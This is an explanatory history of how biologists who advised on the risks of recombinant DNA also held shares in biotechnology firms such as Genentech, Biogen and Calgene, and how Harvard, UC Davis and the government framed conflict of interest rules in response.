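# Scientists who held shares in biotechnology companies while advising on the risks, and the parallel in AI

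## How biologists came to own shares in the industry they advised on

From the late 1970s, many of the molecular biologists whom governments consulted about the dangers of genetic engineering also founded, advised or part-owned the companies that sold it. This was new to biology, and it raised the question of whether scientists can give sound advice on the risks of a technology while holding shares whose value depends on it. Over the following decades, universities, journals and the US government wrote rules to address the problem. The same question now comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), where some government advisers and safety researchers hold, or have given up, shares in AI companies.

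### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the method that became standard in the 1970s, an enzyme cuts the DNA at a chosen point and leaves a short single strand sticking out at each end. These "sticky" ends let a foreign gene join a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that floats free inside a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the plasmid each time it divides. Time magazine reported in a 1981 cover story that a cell that divides every twenty minutes can have billions of descendants within a day, all making whatever the new gene codes for. That could be insulin, but people feared it could also be a toxin.

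The safety worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the work at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg's group dropped the experiment. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to get frog DNA to copy itself inside *E. coli*. Yi argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that this result increased both the safety worry and the commercial interest, since it suggested that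 bacteria could carry genes from almost any organism.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists to hold off on giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and on joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Researchers kept to this voluntary pause. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that the work could resume under strict guidelines. They had little data to go on, as Berg acknowledges in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, left the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technique off the agenda. Yi quotes one participant who later complained that the conference had done little about the effect of big business on universities.

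The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) turned the Asilomar conclusions into working rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had set up the committee in 1974. The RAC ranked experiments by hazard and matched them to four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and to strains of bacteria that seemed unlikely to spread to people. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the RAC's members were mainly biomedical researchers, and the guidelines did not bind private companies, which took no NIH grants.

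At a public hearing on the draft in 1976, Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, warned that outsiders might think the researchers had vested interests in the guidelines, because they did the experiments themselves. He was talking about research rather than shares, but Boyer had already started his company two months before the NIH issued the guidelines that June.

### Founders and shareholders

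Boyer founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, less than two years after signing the letter that called for the pause. A group of businessmen and scientists, including Walter Gilbert of Harvard, founded Biogen in 1978. Mark Ptashne, a colleague in Gilbert's department, started the Genetics Institute in 1980, after Harvard had considered taking a stake and backed out. Berg helped to found DNAX, a biotechnology research institute, the same year, according to the Science History Institute's *Paul Berg*. Cohen was opposing laws to control the research and, by Yi's account, was reluctant to join a business that would damage his credibility, so he turned down a place at Genentech and served only as a scientific adviser to Cetus, a firm in Berkeley.

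Genentech first sold shares to the public in the autumn of 1980, and the price rose from $35 to $89 within minutes. The company had 140 employees, sold no product to the public and had made a profit in only one year. Buyers were paying for what they expected it to become, so anything that changed those expectations, including a safety rule, could move the price a long way. Boyer became a multimillionaire on paper. Time reported that companies were offering new PhDs $30,000 a year and a little stock, while senior researchers received large portions of the firms and others consulted for $1,000 a day or more. *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft proposal for a history of the industry, counts eighty new biotechnology firms opened in 1981 alone.

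Biologists had little experience of owning shares in an industry they advised on. *Biotechnology* (Johnson, 1981), a Congressional Research Service brief, reports that in the mid-1950s the federal government funded about 55% of university science and industry funded 8%. By the late 1960s the federal share had passed 70% and industry's had fallen below 3%. The scientists who met at Asilomar had therefore built their careers when public money dominated. Then federal funding grew more slowly, companies under pressure from foreign competitors looked for new ideas, and in 1980 Congress and the Supreme Court made it easier to patent research results.

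Chemists and physicists had sold their discoveries decades earlier with less fuss. Johnson collected three reasons that writers of the time gave for treating biology as a different case:

- Speed. Biological techniques seemed to reach the market much faster than discoveries in chemistry and physics had.
- Breadth of specialties. In the physical sciences, commercial work often involved a small number of specialists. Genetic engineering drew in geneticists, biochemists, cell biologists, microbiologists, immunologists and others.
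- Range of uses. Companies saw applications in medicine, farming, waste disposal, speciality chemicals, energy and oil recovery.

Johnson also thought it possible that biology, with its first saleable technology, was having the growing pains that the physical sciences had fifty years before. That may be right about the universities, but the breadth of specialties involved probably mattered for advice on risk. A government that wanted an expert opinion on recombinant DNA would turn to the same geneticists and microbiologists whom the companies were recruiting, and it had few experts in neighbouring fields to ask instead. Because the change was so fast, the government faced this problem before anyone had written rules for it.

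### What a conflict of interest is

A widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by the National Academies' Institute of Medicine. It defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgments or actions about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as honest research or the welfare of patients. For a scientist advising on recombinant DNA, it would be public safety. A secondary interest is something else that could sway the same judgment, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend.

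Under this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation, so a biologist who advised on safety while owning Genentech shares had one from the first day, even if the advice was entirely honest. Harvard University (2010) took the same approach in its rules for faculty, which state that recognising a conflict does not in itself imply wrongdoing. If the shares distort someone's judgment, the National Academies treat the result as a different and worse offence, such as scientific misconduct. They do not think money corrupts more than ambition does, but rules focus on money because it is easier to measure.

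People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them, or that others should judge the advice and not the adviser's finances. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, that most people who depend on expert advice cannot assess it, and that those who can may find out only after the damage. Recombinant DNA is a fairly good example. In 2004 Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. He was not neutral, having helped to found DNAX in 1980, but Time had reported in 1981 that tests made the doomsday scenarios look very unlikely. The scientists who thought the danger small therefore seem to have been right, but almost nobody outside the field could have known that in 1975, so laypeople had to decide whom to trust.

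The National Academies judge how serious a conflict of interest is by the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the tie, how much discretion the person has, how much harm a bad judgment could do, and whether anyone independent checks it. An adviser on national safety rules can have a serious conflict by several of these measures, because the advice affects every laboratory in the country and depends more on judgment than on settled data.

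### Why shares differ from a fee

Suppose an adviser owns 1% of a biotechnology company worth $100 million, and the government is considering a safety rule that would cut the company's value by 20%. If the rule goes through, the adviser's $1 million stake will lose $200,000. A colleague on the same panel who consults for the company for a fixed fee of $10,000 would lose nothing immediately.

This matters even if the adviser does not have the deciding vote. If the adviser's recommendation raises the chance of the rule by ten percentage points, the recommendation costs the adviser an expected $20,000 (a tenth of $200,000), which is still twice the colleague's whole fee.

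The colleague has a conflict too, since the company might not renew the contract. But an earlier study, the National Academies' *Academic-Industry Relationships*, distinguishes between the two kinds of payment, because a consulting fee pays for work as the consultant does it and brings no direct future gain beyond the chance of more work. The value of shares depends on how the company does later, and a safety adviser has some influence over that.

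Genentech's history suggests that shareholders don't always want weaker rules, because a strict rule can be worth money to a company that has found a way round it. The NIH guidelines were strictest on natural DNA from higher organisms, and cloning the human insulin gene from it required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines barely restricted. Rivals working with natural DNA had a harder time, and Yi argues that without Asilomar one of them might have beaten Genentech. An adviser's shares therefore show a financial interest in the advice, but it takes some knowledge of the business to tell whether that interest favours stricter or weaker rules.

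### Five safeguards

Institutions have five basic ways of dealing with an adviser like the one in the example, listed here from mildest to most severe.

1. Disclosure. The adviser reports the shares to an employer, a funder, a journal or the public. The $200,000 is still at stake, and other people now know about it.
2. Management by a committee. A committee reviews the report and sets conditions, for example that someone independent checks the work. The adviser keeps the shares and stays involved.
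3. Recusal. The adviser keeps the shares but stays out of any discussion or decision about the rule. The panel loses that person's expertise on the very question where it may need it.
4. Divestment. The adviser sells the shares and can then take part. The $200,000 is no longer at stake, though the adviser gives up any later rise in the price.
5. Prohibition. The institution forbids anyone in the post to hold such shares at all, whatever matter is on the table.

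The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, from the same 2009 report, treats disclosure as essential, because an institution cannot act on a tie it does not know about, but insufficient, because disclosing a tie does not remove it. Some critics think even disclosure goes too far, since it invites readers to judge the author's biography instead of the work. The National Academies recommend that an institution ask early on whether the person should give up either the interest or the task, though in their committee's experience institutions often leave this question until last. Governments can also be lenient and grant a waiver, which is official written permission to take part in a matter despite a financial interest in it.

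### Researcher, adviser, official

The right safeguard depends on what the scientist is doing, and the same person may have several roles. If researchers' shares sway how they run experiments or report results, the harm is a slanted finding, which other laboratories may eventually correct. In the United States, universities do most of the work of overseeing their researchers' conflicts of interest. The Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, has required most grant recipients to have a conflict of interest policy since 1995, but leaves them considerable discretion over its contents.

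Advisers tell a government how dangerous something is and how it might respond. Officials make the decision, but those who cannot assess the science themselves have to rely on their advisers. The rules for federal employees, backed by a federal ethics statute, are usually summarized as disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. A professor who holds a grant and sits on a federal panel can be subject to both the university's policy and the panel's, which have different limits.

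In the recombinant DNA debate, the researchers and the advisers were almost entirely the same people. Boyer did the experiments and signed the call for a pause, and the RAC, which drafted the guidelines, consisted mainly of working researchers. The NIH, under its director, Donald Fredrickson, made the decision, but its 1976 guidelines broadly followed the scientific experts' recommendations despite objections at the public hearing. The advisers therefore had much of the influence of officials without having to follow the rules that applied to officials.

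## Company ties in the recombinant DNA safety debate

In March 1980 the US government told the Supreme Court to discount a Harvard biologist's assurance about the safety of genetic engineering because he had helped found a company that did it. The exchange took up one footnote in a patent case. The briefs on both sides show who had relied on his opinion and for what purpose.

### The Gilbert footnote

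Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, made a bacterium to digest oil spills by moving natural plasmids from one strain to another, without using recombinant DNA. The Patent Office would not patent a living thing. C-IP2's *Forty Years Since Diamond v Chakrabarty* (2021) recounts that the Commissioner of Patents took the case to the Supreme Court after an appeals court sided with Chakrabarty. The Court ruled five to four on 16 June 1980 that inventors can patent a live, human-made microorganism, according to EBSCO (2021).

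Genentech filed a brief as an amicus curiae, an outsider with an interest in the outcome. The government had argued that the controversy over genetic engineering was a reason to leave the question to Congress. Genentech's lawyer, Kiley, replied in *Brief on Behalf of Genentech, Inc., Amicus Curiae* (1980) that the controversy had largely died down. He quoted Walter Gilbert, who had told the Los Angeles Times a week earlier that "worries about the dangers of genetic engineering have all but disappeared".

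The brief introduced Gilbert as a doctor "of Harvard University" without mentioning that he had helped to form Biogen and chaired its scientific board. A later footnote praised Biogen's work on interferon, a possible cancer drug, and described the firm as a small venture capital company like Genentech, again without mentioning Gilbert. The omission mattered because Gilbert looked like an independent witness, whereas any judge could see that Genentech wanted patents and could discount its claims about safety.

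The government replied on 12 March with *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (McCree and Nakamura, 1980), by Wade McCree, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, and Joseph Nakamura, the Patent Office's solicitor. They conceded that the argument over recombinant DNA might be less intense than two or three years before, but thought it was still a cause for concern. In a footnote, they described Gilbert's position at Biogen and concluded that he was "hardly an impartial observer" on biohazards, the dangers that engineered organisms might pose to people or the environment.

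They took the facts about Biogen from the same Los Angeles Times article that Kiley had quoted. Gilbert, who later left Harvard to run the company, had therefore not hidden his tie to it, and the newspaper's readers could consider the tie when judging his remark. Genentech's lawyer left out the tie when quoting the remark in court.

The footnote attacked Gilbert's credibility but did not try to show that he was wrong. Kiley also had evidence independent of Gilbert. The director of the NIH had approved large-scale production of insulin with recombinant bacteria, the agency was funding 717 projects in the field, and preliminary government studies had reportedly found no significant danger. The government's position was a little awkward because the NIH loosened its safety guidelines again on 29 January 1980, the day after Genentech filed its brief. McCree and Nakamura were also trying to win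 a case, which gave them their own reason to play up the controversy.

Chakrabarty was their better witness. In 1978 he had written that seeding an oil spill with huge numbers of his bacterium might upset the local ecological balance. He considered this hazard harder to dismiss than others and wanted toxicity tests before any large-scale manufacture. He had also destroyed an engineered strain of *E. coli* because he thought it might do harm in the human gut. His employer, General Electric, stood to own the patent on the oil-eating bacterium, so his warnings ran against its commercial interest, and an outsider could reasonably give them more weight than Gilbert's reassurance. A company tie weakens a scientist's statement as evidence when the statement favours the company, but may strengthen it otherwise.

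### Boyer, Cohen and the bills of 1977

Scientists with company ties had taken part in the safety debate for several years by then. The debate was most heated in 1977, when Congress considered bills to turn the NIH guidelines into law. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let federal inspectors examine laboratories and destroy suspect organisms, backed by heavy daily fines. It would also have let towns set stricter rules.

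*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in a radical science magazine, reported that some drug companies and academic scientists who had fought legal controls came to support a federal law because they hoped it would override local restrictions. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had imposed a six-month moratorium on the higher-containment experiments in 1976. A company choosing where to build a laboratory could well prefer one predictable national rule to differing local ones.

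Herbert Boyer signed the call for a pause in July 1974, almost two years before he founded Genentech, so his caution cannot have come from his interest in the company. By the time he appeared before a Senate subcommittee in November 1977, he held a large stake in it. The chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, wanted to know whether Boyer's department at the University of California, San Francisco, had followed the guidelines. Most of the questions were about Boyer's colleague William Rutter, whose laboratory had cloned the insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Stevenson questioned both men step by step about what they had done, and warned them that if regulation followed, they would be to blame for bringing it on their peers.

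Boyer's group got bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone, and the university sent the NIH no memorandum about the experiment because Genentech had paid for it under contract. The episode shows that company money could keep an experiment out of the NIH's paperwork even when a university scientist did it on campus, though it is little evidence of Boyer's opinion of the risks.

Stanley Cohen tried more directly to influence the law. In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history, Cohen (2009) describes lobbying in the House of Representatives and playing a part in Kennedy's decision to withdraw his bill. He also ran an experiment to show that genetic recombination happens in nature, which was relevant to whether doing it in the laboratory posed a new kind of hazard. Cohen consulted for Cetus in this period. He was probably already advising the company when he lobbied,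 though the start of that work is harder to date than the founding of Genentech.

Cohen's view of the controls seems to predate his lobbying in 1977, however. A draft of the 1974 paper on frog DNA had raised concerns about biohazards, and that summer Cohen signed the letter calling for a pause. In February 1975 he voted against the consensus statement at Asilomar. Genentech did not exist yet and hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA, so a commercial motive is a much weaker explanation for that vote than for the lobbying two years later. If Cohen had made up his mind by Asilomar, his work for Cetus may have given him a stake in a position he already held.

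Ronald Cape, the president of Cetus, testified at House hearings on 30 March 1977, and his commercial interest was clear. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, was on the same witness list, identified as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University, debated Baltimore in late 1979 for the journal Nature. Krimsky recalled in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sheldon Krimsky on Conflicts of Interest in Science* that Baltimore held equity in companies at the time of the debate. His recollection does not establish that Baltimore owned any shares when he testified in 1977.

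### Who sat on the RAC

The RAC had more influence over the rules than any witness before Congress. Park and Thacher complained that the panel that wrote the guidelines consisted mostly of scientists who already used recombinant DNA or planned to, and that some of its advisers had direct commercial interests. They did not name those advisers, but they did name one member with an industry job, Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute, the basic research arm of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1976 Udenfriend said he feared "brush fires" if communities helped decide on biohazards. His tie to the company was a salary, which may not have included shares, and many academics with no industry job shared his dislike of outside control.

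In late 1978, after some prodding from the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Fredrickson expanded the RAC to include people with social as well as scientific perspectives. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the first RAC had left wider questions to a separate committee that advised the NIH director. He thinks the expanded RAC came to represent the spectrum of public opinion.

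Safeguards against members' financial interests are much less prominent in this history. Walters gives five reasons why NIH oversight worked, including public meetings, a large published record and the wider membership, but none is a rule about members' shares. As late as 1985, Krimsky was recommending that scientists publicly disclose their company ties when they joined advisory committees, which suggests that these ties were not routinely public.

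The city of Cambridge was more careful about conflicts of interest. In 1976 it asked a board of residents to advise on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and chose people with no personal or professional stake in the research. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict. Members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians and an engineer. After more than four months and 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under stricter conditions than the NIH's.

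Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly also submitted proposals to the RAC voluntarily, and in 1980 and 1981 the committee wrote safety standards for large-scale production. For the first time, members had to decide whether to close a meeting to review information a company wanted to keep secret. Fredrickson encouraged them to take on this role until the Food and Drug Administration could develop its own expertise. He was later pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the manufacturing plant.

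That arrangement probably let the government see more industrial work than it otherwise would have. It also weakened independent checking of advice, which is one of the best protections against a conflicted adviser. Outsiders at an open meeting could object when a member with company ties defended an experiment, but they had no such chance when the meeting was closed.

### The quarrel over expertise

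The best-known complaint about the RAC came from Martin Alexander, a professor of agronomy at Cornell who had chaired a study group on recombinant DNA for the Environmental Protection Agency. He told the Boston Globe in 1984 that nobody asks the chemical industry to decide whether it causes problems, "but that is what they do at NIH". An article in the May/June 1985 issue of Science for the People, a magazine critical of the industry, used the remark to support the charge that molecular biologists dominated the committee and gave it a professional bias.

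Alexander objected to a profession judging itself, and his remark would apply equally to a RAC whose members owned no shares. The dispute at the time was over releasing engineered bacteria outdoors, and an agronomist might well know things about this that a molecular biologist did not. Divestment would not fix this problem, and the obvious remedy is to appoint people from other fields. The 1978 expansion partly did so, but the critics were not satisfied. Ross Feldberg, a Tufts scientist writing in the same issue, said that the non-scientists on the committee could carry out policies but not make them.

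The main defence was that the people with company ties knew the most. In a 1984 report, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued that an expert who works with industry may be more objective than a pure academic, because they understand development as well as research. It also worried that disclosure would lead people to dismiss sound testimony just because the expert had company ties. Krimsky replied in the magazine that the agency had confused objectivity with breadth of experience, and that industry experience helps only without a financial interest.

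Krimsky has the stronger argument about objectivity, but he doesn't refute the practical case for including experts. The RAC had to rank hundreds of kinds of experiment by hazard, so it needed someone who knew how plasmids behave. A lay board like Cambridge's could question experts and set general conditions, but it would have struggled to write the detailed rules. Krimsky thought that a few scientists with company ties did little harm as long as enough others stayed independent, and he had begun to count how many had such ties.

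### How the rules loosened, 1976 to 1982

The 1976 guidelines were strict and included no clear procedure for changing them. Walters thinks the lack of a procedure was a bigger problem than the strictness, because any proposal to revise the rules looked like an attempt to break them. The changes then came in several steps, while the biotechnology industry was growing.

| Date | The rules | The companies |
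|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | The NIH issues guidelines that bind the researchers it funds | Genentech is two months old |
| 1979 | A general relaxation; the NIH allows work on tumour viruses | Biogen is about a year old |
| January 1980 | A further revision, with voluntary compliance for institutions that take no NIH money | Genentech is still a private company |
| 1980–81 | Some scientists propose abolishing the RAC and making all the rules voluntary; the NIH loosens them further and keeps the RAC | Genentech sells shares to the public; Berg helps to found DNAX; many new firms open |
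| 1982 | Local institutions take over most of the remaining oversight | The boom in new firms continues |

Gerry Waneck, a molecular biologist, wrote in Science for the People that by January 1980 the guidelines had "degenerated" into a voluntary code for institutions without NIH funding, and that the NIH abandoned oversight at a RAC meeting in February 1982. His first complaint seems overstated, since the guidelines had never bound private companies. Walters, by contrast, describes the same period as the end of a task the RAC had essentially completed, and estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most.

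### Whether ownership explains the change

The dates are evidence against the theory that shareholders loosened the rules. The guidelines were already much weaker by January 1980, before Genentech sold shares to the public and before most of the other companies existed. Causation probably ran partly the other way, because looser rules made companies easier to start and more attractive to invest in.

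Scientists without company ties were also changing their minds. In June 1977 a majority of the molecular biologists at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of specialist research meetings, declared publicly that earlier warnings about the hazards, including their own, had been exaggerated. Genentech was fourteen months old and Biogen did not yet exist, so few of them can have owned shares in a recombinant DNA company. Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at the NIH, had been one of the earliest advocates of caution, but by 1979 she worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly and that the RAC was becoming a "ponderous" regulator. Other industrialised countries loosened their rules at about the same time.

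This is fairly good evidence that the rules would have loosened even if no biologist had owned shares. It is weaker evidence that the biologists were impartial, because those without shares still had a lot to gain. Park and Thacher listed publications, appointments, recognition and eventual entry into business among the rewards for exploiting a discovery quickly, and they reported that the scientists at the Gordon Conference were alarmed about government interference in their work. Feldberg, who was unsympathetic to the industry, attributed the relaxation to competition with European and Japanese scientists, the difficulty of measuring risks compared with benefits, and fear of giving the public more control over science, but did not mention share ownership.

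The proposals of 1980 and 1981 to abolish the RAC and make the rules voluntary are the most suspicious episode. According to Walters, their supporters included some of the organisers of Asilomar, who had earlier supported the committee's creation. By then Berg, the leading organiser, had helped to found DNAX, and according to Krimsky, Baltimore held equity too. Walters does not name the supporters, so these ties are not evidence against either man. The proposals failed in their strongest form. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, loosened the rules further but kept the committee.

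No epidemic had followed by 1985, which supports the scientists who had lowered their estimates of the risk. Waneck accepted this but still thought the confidence premature. He argued that researchers had done only a few risk experiments in the late 1970s, and that their results were open to other interpretations. Biologists had since learned to make animal genes work inside bacteria and to build plasmids that function in both bacterial and animal cells, so tests of the older methods might not apply to the new ones. The lack of epidemics also did not show whether laboratory workers fell ill more often than other people. Cambridge's board had recommended a national registry of such workers, and activists had asked for one to track tumours, but nobody had set one up by 1985.

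Waneck worked at a biotechnology firm when he wrote this. Like Chakrabarty, he warned about the hazards even though his employer was in the business, so a company tie does not dictate what a scientist will say. Such ties might still shift opinions on average, but the history of recombinant DNA is a poor test of that. Biologists with and without company ties lowered their estimates of the danger during the same years that new data arrived, the controls became more irksome and the companies multiplied. To isolate the effect of ownership, someone would have needed to record comparable scientists' views before and after some of them acquired shares.

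The good safety record does not show whether any particular person was biased. Gilbert's remark to the Los Angeles Times about the danger has held up well, but his connection to Biogen could still have made him readier to reach that view. The justices had no way to tell in 1980, and Genentech's brief omitted the fact that would have prompted them to ask.

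## Harvard and UC Davis write the first campus rules

Universities employed most of the biologists in the safety debate, and in 1981 and 1982 they began to write rules about company ties after two awkward episodes. Harvard nearly became a shareholder in a professor's company. A plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, helped negotiate a research grant from a chemical company, which then bought a fifth of the firm he had co-founded.

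### Harvard's proposal of October 1980

Harvard had taken industry money before 1980, but the idea of taking shares was new that year. Johnson reports that in 1974 the chemical company Monsanto agreed to give Harvard $23 million over twelve years in return for patent rights to a substance that might help tumours grow.

That spring Mark Ptashne wanted to set up a company, Genetics Institute, and Harvard's administrators were looking for money to keep up with inflation. Ptashne's laboratory had developed a gene-splicing technique for making interferon, which Time's *Research vs. profit at Harvard* called the centrepiece of the plan. Harvard would license its patents on Ptashne's work to the company and let it use the university's name to attract investors. In return Harvard would receive royalties on at least some of the patents and 10% of the shares, without investing any money.

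Derek Bok, Harvard's president, put the idea to the faculty on 9 October 1980 in a memorandum written by Daniel Steiner, the university's general counsel. The nine-page memorandum was about "technology transfer", the process of turning university inventions into products. It did not name Ptashne, but many professors knew it was about him. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, later reported that some resented what looked like special treatment, since Harvard had not helped Walter Gilbert start Biogen.

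Professors wanted to know how Harvard would choose between two colleagues with similar proposals, and whether business would draw people away from teaching. Critics could ask whether the university would favour Ptashne over colleagues such as Gilbert when it handed out laboratory space or promotions. Peter Lange, a political scientist, complained that administrators kept changing their account of how much control Harvard would have. Otto Solbrig, a biologist, thought they "saw dollar signs and got excited".

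Johnson cites a reply in the New England Journal of Medicine to the worry about favouritism. The reply was that professors who bring in large grants already influence appointments, because the grants sometimes pay a whole department's salaries. That seems right, but it only means that the shares would have made an existing problem worse.

Bok announced on 17 November that Harvard would not take the shares. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Setbacks*, he thought the plan might compromise academic work by mixing it with financial goals. He did not object to profit as such. The Crimson reported in an editorial a week later that he might consider a similar venture if the university owned no stock in it. In the editorial's view, hostile reactions from the faculty, the press and other universities had left Harvard little choice.

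Ptashne founded Genetics Institute without Harvard. Stanford's biochemistry department rejected a proposal like Harvard's and instead charged companies $12,000 a year for a seminar and visits, but Paul Berg, one of its professors, still helped to found DNAX. A university can avoid its own conflict of interest by refusing shares, but its professors can still own them.

The objections at Harvard were about academic life rather than the dangers of recombinant DNA. But a 10% stake would also have mattered for safety, because most of the oversight passed to local institutions in 1982, and Harvard would then have been supervising experiments by its own business partner.

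### The faculty's rule of October 1981

The affair did push the faculty to look again at its conflict of interest guidelines, which were fifteen years old. These only encouraged professors to consult the university about outside work, and almost nobody did. The Faculty Council, a smaller body that considers issues for the whole faculty, spent seven months on a replacement, and the full faculty adopted it in October 1981. Engelmayer (1981), in *Conflicts of Interest*, describes the main terms:

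- Professors had to report any outside activity that posed a potentially serious conflict to a new committee under Henry Rosovsky, the dean of the faculty.
- They could spend an average of no more than 20% of their working hours on outside activities. Harvard had long had an unwritten limit of one day a week.
- A professor who served as an executive officer of a company was likely to have an unacceptable conflict.
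- The committee would advise professors on whether they could keep a questionable tie. It would not publish what they reported or go looking for violators.

The rule had some effect at once. Rosovsky said that no professor had ever consulted him under the old guidelines, but several told his office about their outside work in the week the council approved the new ones. The Harvard Crimson (1981) wrote that this alone would be a commendable change. But professors still decided for themselves whether a conflict was serious enough to report. Yale considered going further. In December 1982 its president, A. Bartlett Giamatti, announced that the university might begin regulating all its professors' outside employment (The Harvard Crimson, 1982).

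The 20% limit was meant to address what Harvard called a conflict of commitment, in which outside work takes too much of a professor's time or energy. Jeremy Knowles, a Harvard chemist who also consulted, considered this the more dangerous problem because it is harder to spot. A limit on hours does little about biased judgment. It would have allowed a professor to hold $1 million of shares in a company they never visited, but not to consult two days a week for a small fixed fee.

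### Gilbert's resignation

Gilbert had become chief executive of Biogen while still a professor. In March 1982 he announced that he would leave Harvard. Joseph's *Coming to Grips With Biotechnology* quotes him as saying that "you can't do both at once". Rosovsky regretted losing a Nobel laureate but would not make an exception. He said a professor could be a company director but could not hold "a line operating position". Gilbert kept his post at Biogen and gave up his tenure from 1 July.

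Harvard had shown that it would enforce the limit even against Gilbert, one of its most famous scientists, but it objected to his job rather than his equity. Ptashne, who owned part of Genetics Institute, still had a laboratory at Harvard that year, while Gabriel Schmergel ran the company as president.

The rule would probably not have helped the Supreme Court in 1980 either. As chairman of Biogen's scientific board, Gilbert could probably have kept both his positions under it. At most he would have had to file a report with a confidential committee, and the justices could not have read it.

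Berkeley was stricter than Harvard on one point, as it expected full professors not to be company directors. When Edward Penhoet, a biochemist at Berkeley, co-founded a biotechnology company, he compromised by asking to become an adjunct professor, which meant losing his tenure and taking a pay cut.

### Harvard's later changes

In 1988 Harvard returned to starting companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Harvard Has Controversial Scheme to Fund Research* reported that the university was raising $30 million from outside investors for Medical Science Partners, a partnership that would start companies based on medical research. Harvard would receive 10% of any profit and spend it on more research. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president, argued that there was "by definition, no conflict" because the university would not choose the investments.

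That arrangement answered the faculty's old complaint about choosing between colleagues, if the managers were independent. But one of the two partners in charge was a Harvard subsidiary, which weakens Shattuck's argument. Harvard would still have a financial interest in the companies' success, whoever picked them.

The reporting rule took longer to change. In 1991 Harvard's governing board, the Corporation, was asking professors to report their outside activities, and the Faculty Council appointed four members to work out a response (Nguyen, 1991, *Conflict-of-Interest Committee Chosen*). The faculty of arts and sciences relied on professors' own judgment of what might be a conflict until 2012. After that, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences regulates financial conflicts of interest*, professors had to report each year all outside interests above $5,000 that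 might relate to their work, and any equity in a private company. They could still sit on a company's advisory board but not help to manage it.

### Valentine, Allied and Calgene

Raymond Valentine, a plant geneticist at Davis, attended the Asilomar conference in 1975 to represent agricultural research. He returned with a plan for a non-profit institute that would apply recombinant DNA to crops. The administration was not interested, partly because a senior official worried about conflicts of interest, according to UC Davis' *Nothing ventured, nothing gained*. In 1980 Norman Goldfarb, whose family had invested in Genentech, came to see Valentine, and the two founded Calgene. Valentine became vice president for research and development, and other Davis professors served on the company's scientific advisory board.

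Valentine had meanwhile helped lead about two years of negotiations between Davis and the Allied Chemical Corporation. Allied agreed to give the university $2.5 million over five years to study how bacteria supply plants with nitrogen from the air. Shortly after the two sides settled the terms, Allied announced that it had bought 20% of Calgene.

Valentine was now a university investigator on both Allied's grant and a large federal grant in the same field, and an officer of Calgene, which Allied part-owned. Charles Hess, the dean of agriculture, trusted Valentine but thought the conflict was real, because it looked as if work done on university time could pass to Calgene. The timing also raised a question about the terms of Allied's grant, since a professor negotiating for a university should want the best terms from the sponsor, but a company founder has reason to keep a likely investor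 happy. There is no evidence that Valentine gave Allied better terms for this reason, but it would have been very hard for outsiders to find out if he had.

Some of Valentine's colleagues feared that companies would divert graduate students' work or keep useful results secret. Emanuel Epstein, a plant nutrition specialist, questioned whether someone who makes discoveries at a university should start a business with the benefit of public money. Some agricultural researchers also thought that Calgene was competing with them, and Hess believed that dislike of Valentine's self-promotion contributed to the opposition.

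Hess told Valentine to choose between Calgene and the Allied grant. Valentine withdrew from the grant and resigned from the state-funded Agricultural Experiment Station, but kept his professorship and a seat on Calgene's scientific advisory board. By recusing himself rather than divesting, he gave up his role in spending Allied's money, but he had already helped negotiate the grant.

Hess then drafted stronger conflict of interest rules, and by mid-1982 a university committee was preparing detailed recommendations on dealings with industry. Roger Salquist, who later ran Calgene, dismissed the dispute as "dysfunctional babble" that did the company little harm, but he was sure it had discouraged other professors from starting firms.

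### California's disclosure rule

California could require more than Harvard because professors at its state universities are public employees. The state's Political Reform Act of 1974 makes officials disclose certain financial interests and stay out of decisions that affect those interests. But the Fair Political Practices Commission, which administers the act, exempted most academic decisions in 1978, so professors could choose a research topic, apply for funds and design experiments without reporting their shares.

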